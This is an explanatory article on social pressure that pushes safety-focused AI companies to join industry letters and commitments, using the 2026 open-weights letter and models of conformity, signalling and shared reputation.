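# Social pressure on safety-focused AI labs to join industry positions

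## Labs, joint positions and holdouts

In late July 2026, most of the large AI companies in the United States signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not. The letter asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the "most prominent holdout", and its chief executive was publicly denying that he wanted a ban to shield the company from competition.

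AI companies often take joint positions, which are statements, commitments or lobbying stances issued in the name of many companies. A holdout is a company that declines a joint position most of its peers have accepted. Holdouts can lose reputation, business or political standing, and the conformity pressure on a firm consists of the losses it expects if it is seen to hold out. Because the pressure comes from expectation, a firm may sign out of caution even if nobody has threatened it. This also makes the pressure hard to study. A holdout's losses are at least partly visible, but when a company signs to avoid such losses, the only evidence is its signature, which looks the same as a willing supporter's.

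### The labs and the safety label

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. This is a fair list of the frontier labs, although some of the nine trail the leaders. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips and computing power that labs depend on, so they have commercial interests of their own in what the labs tell governments.

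A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that presents reducing severe AI risk as a main purpose. Anthropic, the clearest case, is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this legal form requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "there are products we will not build and risks we will not take", even profitable ones.

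Anthropic calls itself safety-focused, and critics dispute this for opposite reasons. Some think it does too little for safety. The seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the best overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, but no company scored above C- for its handling of existential risk, and the panel faulted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the document the company filed before selling shares to the public played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Others think its safety talk serves its commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) who warn of regulatory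 capture, meaning that rules written in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies.

Neither complaint establishes what Anthropic's leaders privately want. The panel's grades are useful for comparing the nine companies because the same people judged them all, but they are averages of expert opinion about evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the letter existed. "Safety-focused" is best used to describe how a lab presents itself, without implying how much it would give up to act accordingly.

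### What the companies argue about

Open-weight models let people with little money study, adapt and run AI on their own machines. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that developers can never recall the weights once they are public. The debate intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models.

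Chip export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), written by advocates of tighter controls, says the first Trump administration restricted the chipmaking equipment and the Biden administration extended the controls to chips. Companies that sell chips lose customers under these rules, while American labs gain some protection from Chinese rivals.

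Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The signers of the July letter defended it as a widely used technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for its unlawful uses. In its reply, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, arguing that it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually centers on if-then commitments. For example, a lab might commit to adding stronger security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also found that the frameworks' thresholds vary a good deal and that outside checks on compliance remain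 scarce.

### Four channels

Companies take joint positions through open letters, trade associations, voluntary commitments and technical standards. These channels differ most in what happens to a company that does nothing.

A company that does not sign an open letter is visibly missing from the list of signatories. Signing takes a day and creates no continuing duty. The text is usually final when a company receives it, so a company that agrees with most of it must still accept or reject the whole. Open letters from employees are not strictly joint positions, but they can push an employer towards one. In February 2026 more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI declared solidarity with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted that the signatures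 could press both employers to adopt the position of Anthropic, the holdout in this case.

Members of a trade association pay it to lobby on their behalf, so a member that keeps quiet appears to agree with its positions. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025), which protests an export-control bill, opens by introducing the association as "the voice of the U.S. semiconductor industry". Readers cannot tell from this which members were keen and which merely went along. A member that disagrees can argue inside the association, disown its position in public, or leave. Maria Curi reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in September 2026 over the council's opposition to three chip bills.

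A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, that no law enforces. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In China, 17 companies made their own pledges that December. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, is closer to law because it gives signatories a way to comply with duties the EU's AI Act already imposes. Anthropic, describing how it meets several of these commitments, notes considerable overlap in their requirements, so a lab that has done the work for one has done much of it for the next.

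Technical standards are the slowest channel and the least visible to outsiders. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as assessing a risk or testing a product, and company engineers commonly sit on the committees that draft it. It can become binding later, when a law or contract refers to it. This process is still at an early stage in AI. Bengio and colleagues found that the labs' frameworks do not yet fully match international standards for risk management.

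### Less restraint or more

Labs can face pressure for either more or less restraint through each of the four channels. Restraint here means any limit, legal or self-imposed, on how companies develop, release or sell AI. Some joint positions are requests for less restraint, such as a letter against restrictions or an association's campaign against a bill. Others are promises of more restraint or requests for it, such as the Seoul commitments.

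The open-weights letter, dated 24 July, came from companies that wanted fewer limits on open-weight models. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI development. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two letters and named Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories of the later one. OpenAI had by then signed the earlier letter as a company. Its signature and Pachocki's need not conflict, since the letters concern different limits.

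Pressure to conform can weaken a lab's commitment to safety, as when a cautious lab joins its peers in opposing a safety rule, or strengthen it, as when a careless lab signs a safety pledge because everyone else has. The holdout need not be the cautious firm, either. Bengio and colleagues' list of signatories to the EU code for December 2025 includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Meta.

The distinction is crude because less restraint does not automatically mean less safety, and the signers of the July letter would deny that it did in their case. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that wide access helps outsiders find and repair flaws. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected this factual claim as unproven.

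Whom the restraint would bind also matters. Chip controls restrict Nvidia's sales and Chinese developers, and Anthropic gives up little by supporting them. Anthropic also supports mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, which would bind Anthropic itself. Sacks's worry about regulatory capture applies even to that proposal, because a test that a rich lab can afford may keep a poorer one out of the market. In his reply, Amodei praises schemes that would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. It is hard to judge whether such an exemption would be wide enough until someone specifies the threshold.

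### Words, lobbying and binding promises

Pressure can change what a firm says, what it lobbies for, or what it binds itself to do. These often change separately, and much confusion comes from treating a change in one as proof of a change in another.

Public statements are the easiest thing for a lab to change. On 22 July 2026 Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a wary position on open models, and within days OpenAI had signed the letter defending such models. This changed OpenAI's public position, but it is not evidence that OpenAI now lobbies differently in private, let alone that it tests its models less carefully. Public statements and conduct often differ. The Future of Life Institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

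Lobbying is harder to reverse, because legislators and allies remember who backed which bill. Anthropic replied to the July letter in a conciliatory tone and called harmless open-weight models "a public good", but it continued to ask government for chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory testing.

A lab's binding commitments matter most for safety because they govern what happens before a model is released. Anthropic's safety framework shows why their wording matters. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) divides that promise into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, goals on a public roadmap that "are not hard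 commitments", and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. A further set of commitments applies only where Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, more than two weeks before the open-weights letter, so the letter cannot explain it. Anthropic says it adopted the new structure because of a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. A lab could accept that argument about what competitors build without feeling pushed to sign anything, so a weaker promise alone is not a sign of conformity pressure. But the new structure does make joint positions more important. Anthropic lists "advocacy through industry groups" among the ways it hopes to advance its recommendations, and a lab whose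 larger safety aims depend on its rivals' agreement has more to lose from falling out with them.

The policy is "binding" only in a limited sense, since Anthropic calls it voluntary and its changelog lists nine versions in under three years. Legislation can turn such promises into legal obligations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits the labs' frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Government can also work against such commitments. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in the dispute over surveillance and weapons by designating it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence work. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* counts the blacklisting among several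 signs of the company's isolation.

The main recent episodes, in order of date:

| Date | Episode | Channel | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework | Lab's own policy | More restraint | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | Sixteen developers make safety commitments in Seoul | Voluntary commitment | More restraint | Bengio and colleagues |
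| 2025 | The EU code of practice appears and gathers over two dozen signatories | Code of practice | More restraint | Bengio and colleagues |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic over its limits on military use | Government contracting | Less restraint | Axios |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its framework with version 3.0 | Lab's own policy | Less restraint on pausing | GovAI |
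| 24 July 2026 | Companies publish the open-weights letter; Anthropic does not sign | Open letter | Less restraint | Microsoft |
| 28 July 2026 | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees' open letter | More restraint | Willison |
| September 2026 | Anthropic leaves ITI over three chip bills | Trade association | Less restraint | Curi |

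## Why firms sign statements they only partly agree with

Most of the theory relevant to joint positions is about people, and all of the main texts are older than the frontier labs. They address why crowds riot, why hated governments look secure until they fall, and why organisations in the same industry grow alike. Much of this work is based on the idea that the difficulty of standing apart depends on how many others have already joined.

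### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each option. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks in that person's view, and the person joins too.

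Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

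The decision to sign an open letter has the same form. Suppose that endorsing the text would cost firm i an amount d_i, perhaps because the text contradicts what the firm has said before or supports a policy it dislikes. Let s be the share of firms that have signed, and c(s) the cost of silence at that share. Firm i signs when

c(s) ≥ d_i

In an example with ten firms, the penalty for staying silent is c(s) = 10s, where s is the share of firms that have signed, so each new signature adds one unit. The firms' penalties for endorsing the text are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12.

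| Round | Already signed | Cost of silence | Firms that now sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both firms with d = 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | d = 1 and d = 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | d = 3 and d = 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | d = 5 and d = 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | d = 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | None | 9 |

This is a signing cascade, in which each new signature makes silence worse for the firms that have not yet signed. Seven of the nine signatories would have kept quiet if nobody else had signed. The last firm stays out because it would lose 12 by signing and loses only 9 by not signing.

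If the firms with d = 1 and d = 2 both had d = 3 instead, two firms would sign, the penalty for silence would rise to 2, and the cascade would stop because every remaining firm has a d above 2. The average penalty for endorsing, d, would rise only from 4.0 to 4.3, but the number of signatures would drop from nine to two. Someone who counted signatures would conclude that the industry backed the first text and rejected the second. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of private support or opposition. Granovetter calls it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

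An organiser could rescue the second letter by persuading one of the firms with d = 3 to sign early. That firm already faces a penalty of 2 for staying silent, so a small favour, worth 1, is enough to win it over. Its signature brings the count to three and raises the penalty to 3, and the count then grows to five, seven and nine. By the end, the penalty would be much more than 3, and the organiser could withdraw the favour without losing the firm's signature. Signatures collected before publication can therefore matter far more than those that arrive afterwards.

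The spread of opinion matters as well as its average. Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds for joining a riot, with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. The riot ended with roughly six people when the standard deviation was at most about 12.2, but nearly everyone joined when it was just above that.

He also considered people who give their friends' choices more weight. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out when 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. But suppose this person knows 20 of them, 15 of those 20 have joined, and each friend counts double. The weighted count is then 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. For a lab, the signature of its main supplier of computing power could likewise count for more than those of a dozen start-ups. The number of signatories to the July letter is therefore a poor measure of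 the pressure on any one lab.

A company's threshold, meaning how many others must sign before it will, depends on the situation, so a company that holds out on one letter may sign the next one early. Thresholds also don't measure what people think is right. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither approved of stealing cars nor much wanted to do it, but went along because none of them could admit this without losing status.

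### Support that firms only profess

The boys were doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, publicly supporting a view one does not privately hold to avoid the consequences of dissent. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran used the idea to explain why some major revolutions surprised everyone. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few people decide it is safe enough to speak, which makes speaking safer for others, and a government that seemed secure can lose its support.

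If Kuran's account carries over to companies, a holdout may have allies among the signatories, and its open dissent makes it easier for them to dissent too. In the first ten-firm example, suppose a large customer stops caring who signed and the penalty for silence halves, to 5s. If firms could withdraw freely, the number of signatories would fall from nine to six, then five, then four. Real companies can hardly take their names off a published letter without attracting more attention than if they had never signed. They are more likely to withdraw their support quietly, for example by lobbying half-heartedly for the letter's aims or declining to sign the next one.

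This argument is too easy to make, because hidden dissent leaves little trace until it becomes public. A holdout's executives can always claim that their rivals secretly agree with them, and a long list of signatures is consistent with that claim whether or not it is true. Kuran was also writing about people, who have private opinions in a way that companies do not. A company's position results from bargaining among its executives, lawyers, sales staff and researchers, so it can differ from what most of its employees think without anybody having lied.

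### Why silence looks like a motive

The ten-firm example assumes that staying silent hurts a firm more as the list of signatories grows. Bernheim (1994) offers a reason why it might. In his theory of conformity, people care about their own consumption and their status. Status depends on what others believe about their predispositions, which others can only infer from their actions. When status matters enough, many people conform to one rigid standard of behaviour despite having different tastes, but no conformity appears when status matters little.

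In Bernheim's model, only people with the most extreme tastes refuse to conform, so observers take even a small departure from the norm as a sign of extreme tastes. A company that agrees with nine-tenths of a letter but doesn't sign it may therefore get almost no credit for its partial agreement. But the model can also produce several subcultures, each with its own norm. A lab whose employees, investors and customers admire caution may lose little standing with the people it most needs when it refuses a letter the rest of the industry has signed.

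The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom derived a harsher result about silence in separate 1981 papers. In a simple example, each seller knows the quality of their product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers assume a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by offering proof. Buyers then assume that a silent seller averages 25, which gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to offer proof too. This repeats until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

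A company's refusal to sign an industry letter does not reliably show that it wants the government to hobble its competitors, though critics often assume that a company with nothing to hide would have signed. Their inference holds in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, where a seller of poor goods cannot prove that they are good and all buyers prefer higher quality. But a company that dislikes a letter can sign it as easily as one that likes it, and some of the letter's audience would think more highly of a company for refusing. A company that agrees with only part of the text also has a reason not to sign, even if it has nothing to hide.

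A company may be silent about a statement because its lawyers are still reading it, an important customer opposes the statement, or nobody asked the company to sign. It may also want to hurt its rivals, or it may dispute one claim in the text, which is the reason Amodei gave for Anthropic in July.

How much weight to give the last explanation depends on how common the others are. Suppose that 20 of every 100 companies want restrictions for selfish reasons, and all 20 stay silent. If a quarter of the other 80 also stay silent, for harmless reasons, then half of the silent companies have selfish motives. If only one in twenty of the other 80 stays silent, the proportion rises to five in six. Suspicion of a holdout therefore grows as more companies sign, even though nobody has learned anything new about that company. This is one reason c(s) slopes upward.

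A lab that refuses to sign can publish its reasons, but a selfish company could publish the same ones. The lab would be more persuasive if it did something a selfish company would avoid, such as supporting a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

### Free riders, suppliers and imitation

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson asked why companies contribute to a common cause at all. If lobbying defeats a bill, every company the bill would have hurt benefits, including those that did nothing. Olson's answer was selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a company contributes. A trade association can reserve services and committee seats for its members, but the organiser of an open letter can reserve little for signatories except goodwill and future business.

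Olson argues that a firm that shares the group's aims but doesn't sign is a free rider, and it should do fairly well unless someone can withhold something from it. To show that firms are under pressure to sign, one would need to find something that the holdout lost and the signatories kept. Olson's argument fits less well when the holdout opposes the group's aims, because it gets no free benefit from its peers and may lose if they succeed.

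*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations more alike once they form an established field. In the coercive process, an organisation yields to those it depends on, including the state. In the mimetic process, it copies others because it is unsure what to do. In the normative process, people with similar professional training bring the same standards to different employers.

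Frontier labs are exposed to all of the processes DiMaggio and Powell describe. They buy computing power from a few companies, they cannot yet measure many of the risks of their own models, and they hire from the same pool of researchers. If the theory is right about dependency, a lab with one supplier should move towards that supplier's positions more than a lab with several, and a holdout that keeps the same dependencies should find its position harder to maintain each year. The normative pressure from shared hiring could favour restraint, because researchers who change employers bring their safety concerns with them. But the theory concerns structures and practices that converge over years, so it explains little about why a company signs a letter in a particular week.

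Firms may imitate each other without being pressured. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1998), in *Learning from the behavior of others*, argue that people often converge because they treat other people's decisions as information. A small company that sees that forty legal departments have approved a statement may reasonably conclude that it is harmless and skip its own review. If most of the forty reasoned the same way, the list reflects the judgment of only the first few signers. Bikhchandani and colleagues use such informational cascades to explain why mass behaviour is prone to error. A company that declines to sign may be the only one that read the statement closely, or it may know less than the others.

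### A reputation in common

Companies have another reason to care what their rivals do if outsiders cannot tell them apart. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons", in which one firm's conduct changes how people judge the rest. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes an executive at the oil company Amoco who complained after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". It also cites earlier research on share prices, which found that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

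Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. For each of 92 industrial accidents that injured or killed someone, they measured how far other chemical firms' share prices departed from their expected path over the next five days. Two events divided the period. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. From late 1989, the American industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a safety and public outreach programme that it made a condition of membership.

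One firm's accident harmed other firms more after Bhopal, and less after the programme began. Barnett and King's results also suggest that the programme reduced the damage members' accidents did to the broader industry. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes during the 1990s as the cause. Earlier studies had also found that members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, so the programme may have reassured investors more than it improved the plants.

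If this is right, companies outside the programme benefited from something members paid for, which gave members a reason to resent them. A safety-focused lab can irritate its peers in another way, by telling the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether or not the warning is correct, it damages the reputation of every company that builds such systems, so rivals may react to it much as chemical companies react to an explosion at a competitor's plant.

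But companies share a reputation only while outsiders lump them together. A lab that persuades outsiders to judge it separately can benefit from being different. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, describe a tension between protecting a whole industry's reputation and raising one company's reputation above its competitors'. A lab that refuses to sign has usually chosen the second strategy, at least on that issue.

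Which firms face pressure also depends on how the industry's shared reputation forms. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of joint action by European chlorine companies, suggests that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its quality depends on the poorest contributor. Companies in that position have reason to press a careless firm to sign a safety pledge. They have reason to press a careful firm only if its caution makes the rest look bad or if it asks for laws they do not want.

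### Why organisers want everyone

The tenth signature matters even after nine firms have signed, because legislators will ask about the missing company, and a holdout gives the other side a witness who knows the industry from within. The organiser in the first ten-firm example could win the last signature by softening the text until the harm to that firm from endorsing it falls from 12 to 9. Alternatively, the organiser could criticise the holdout, raising the harm from staying silent by a third, so that it reaches 12 once nine firms have signed. Softening the text may disappoint the companies that wanted it strong, so criticism can be the easier option.

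Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, provide experimental evidence that a complete list of signatories has special value. They studied whether companies can head off strict laws by adopting modest rules of their own. They surveyed three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, government officials and activists, whom they reached with help from the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The experiments tested how each group responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes, and whether the response changed when every company in the industry had joined.

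Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when all the companies in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra said the strategy signals to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are dealing with a problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

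Officials and activists reacted in the same way as ordinary voters, which matters because people who follow an issue closely might be expected to be harder to satisfy. Still, the experiments measured only what people said they wanted after reading about a programme. They did not follow a real bill through a legislature, where opponents would have had months to point out how little the companies had promised. There is also experimental evidence that a company's announcement can instead increase support for a law, perhaps because it persuades people that the problem is real. This effect apparently depends on the audience's politics.

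If the result carries over to AI, a lab that wants binding rules faces a dilemma. Joining a modest safety pledge may reduce public demand for the law it favours, most of all if its signature completes the list. Refusing avoids this but makes the lab look less committed to safety than companies that promised very little. The organisers have good reason to press hardest on the last company yet to sign, even if it already does better than the pledge requires.

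### Agreement, profit or pressure

This theory may not be needed to explain who signed the July letter. Companies that sell chips or build products on free models had obvious commercial reasons to sign, and many others may have agreed with it. If all nine signatories in the first example had d = 0, the final list would be the same, even though no firm had felt any pressure.

People can act at the same time without influencing each other. Granovetter illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the share of others who must act before that person does. If most thresholds are either 0 or 100 percent, so that people would act the same way whatever others did, Granovetter regards the model as in effect falsified.

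The order of signing offers some evidence, because nine firms with d = 0 all sign at once, whereas a cascade takes several rounds. Granovetter suggested estimating each person's threshold from the number of people who had acted earlier, though he admitted that this is circular unless the estimates then predict something new. He reported one attempt at such a prediction by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Granovetter advised caution even about the good results, because some characteristics may have resulted from adoption.

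Social pressure is harder to study in open letters than in villages because organisers gather many signatures in private, so the published order may not be the order in which people signed. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter late, which could reflect mounting pressure or slow legal review.

The explanation that companies sign because it is profitable is also ambiguous. A company may expect to profit from the policy that a letter supports, but as Olson pointed out, it would receive that profit whether or not it contributed. The profit therefore better explains why the company likes the letter than why it signed, although signing takes so little effort that a mild preference may be enough. If the company signs to keep a supplier's goodwill, the benefit depends on being seen to sign, so this commercial motive is a form of conformity pressure.

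The best test would hold the text and the companies fixed while varying what companies know about their peers and what their peers can see. Each explanation then leads to a different pattern:

| Reason for signing | Few peers have signed, signature public | Many peers have signed, signature secret | Many peers have signed, signature public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, or gains from the policy | Signs | Signs | Signs |
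| Learns from peers' decisions | Does not sign | Signs | Signs |
| Fears standing apart | Does not sign | Does not sign | Signs |

A company that has learned from its peers that a statement is sound will endorse it even in private, while a company that only fears their disapproval has no reason to endorse it unless they will find out.

Nobody is likely to run this experiment on frontier labs, so researchers must approximate it. They could compare a company's signature with what it told officials before the letter circulated, or with confidential votes inside a trade association. Internal messages that emerge in a lawsuit would be better evidence. A signature that differs from an earlier document is only weak evidence of pressure, because companies sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The case for pressure is much stronger if the company's public position changes while its private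 advice to officials stays the same, and if the change follows a supplier's or customer's signature rather than new facts about the letter's subject. If the company's private documents from before the letter already support the text, pressure isn't needed to explain the signature.

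## Open letters: the July 2026 letter on open-weight models

Officials in Washington were worried about Chinese AI models before Kimi K3 appeared. The State Department warned American companies about them on 8 July 2026, according to a timeline by the news site State of AI. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled K3 in mid-July. Around 20 July, reports emerged that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict access to advanced Chinese open-weight models. The next day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction foreign models built by stealing from American companies.

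The alleged theft was distillation. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, a closed Anthropic model, and Moonshot denied it. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". He threatened offenders with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US export blacklist.

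On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* explains that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. Willison thought this made it reasonable for American companies to fear that the government would limit open-weight models too.

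### The text and its organisers

Microsoft published the letter on its website on Friday 24 July. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition that lowers costs, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that having only a few closed models would create single points of failure.

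The letter's signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. A company could therefore sign it without publicly defending a Chinese competitor.

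Accounts differ on who organised the letter. Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding it, Shepard describes a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and Axios calls it the letter of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang did the most to publicise it, sharing it in his first post on X. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 11 million views. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two days before the post, Huang was urging Washington to embrace models like Kimi.

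Who organised the letter matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both buy many Nvidia chips, though there is no public evidence that Nvidia or Microsoft threatened anyone who refused to sign.

### Who signed, and when

The Microsoft letter had 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

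Even 25 overstated the number of independent supporters. 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, reports that one signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group that two other signatories, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, took the lead in founding. The final list also includes both GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, and both Red Hat and its owner, IBM.

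OpenAI was the first of the big companies missing from the original signatories to join. It probably signed sooner than press accounts suggest, which usually say it joined "over the weekend". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) already named OpenAI as one of 32 signatories. If the article's timestamp is in Beijing time, Xinhua published it at about 2 a.m. on Saturday in California, less than 17 hours after the first reports of the letter.

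Google joined the signatories between Saturday and early Monday. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed over the weekend, though Elon Musk had endorsed the letter the day it appeared. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) still listed Amazon as absent early on 27 July, but the company had signed by the next day, when State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) described it as Anthropic's largest investor.

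One source conflicts with this order. MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026) is time-stamped 24 July but lists Amazon and Google as signatories. The most likely explanation is that MLex, a regulatory news service, updated the summary without changing the time stamp. Signatory counts also differ. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models*, found 77 names on 27 July, while State of AI was still reporting "more than 50" on 28 July. Both statements can be true, but State of AI's figure was probably out of date.

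| Date | Signatories | Large AI companies reported as new | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral | Microsoft |
| 24–25 July | 32 | OpenAI | Xinhua |
| 27 July, early | 50 | Google | Benzinga |
| 27 July | 77 | Cohere | Hemmadi |
| 28 July | More than 50 | Amazon | State of AI |
| 2 August | 235 | None | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | None | Microsoft |

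The list of signatories grew fastest after the best-known companies had joined, as would be expected if companies signed because others had. But most of the later signatories were small firms with their own reasons to support the letter, and many may not have heard of it until it was in the news.

### What OpenAI and Google said

Neither company publicly explained why it was not on the first list. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google", which had "long benefited from open source". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared Huang's post on the Saturday. Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026) reports that Hassabis pointed to 300 million downloads of Google's open Gemma models and said responsible standards should guide the release of both open and closed models.

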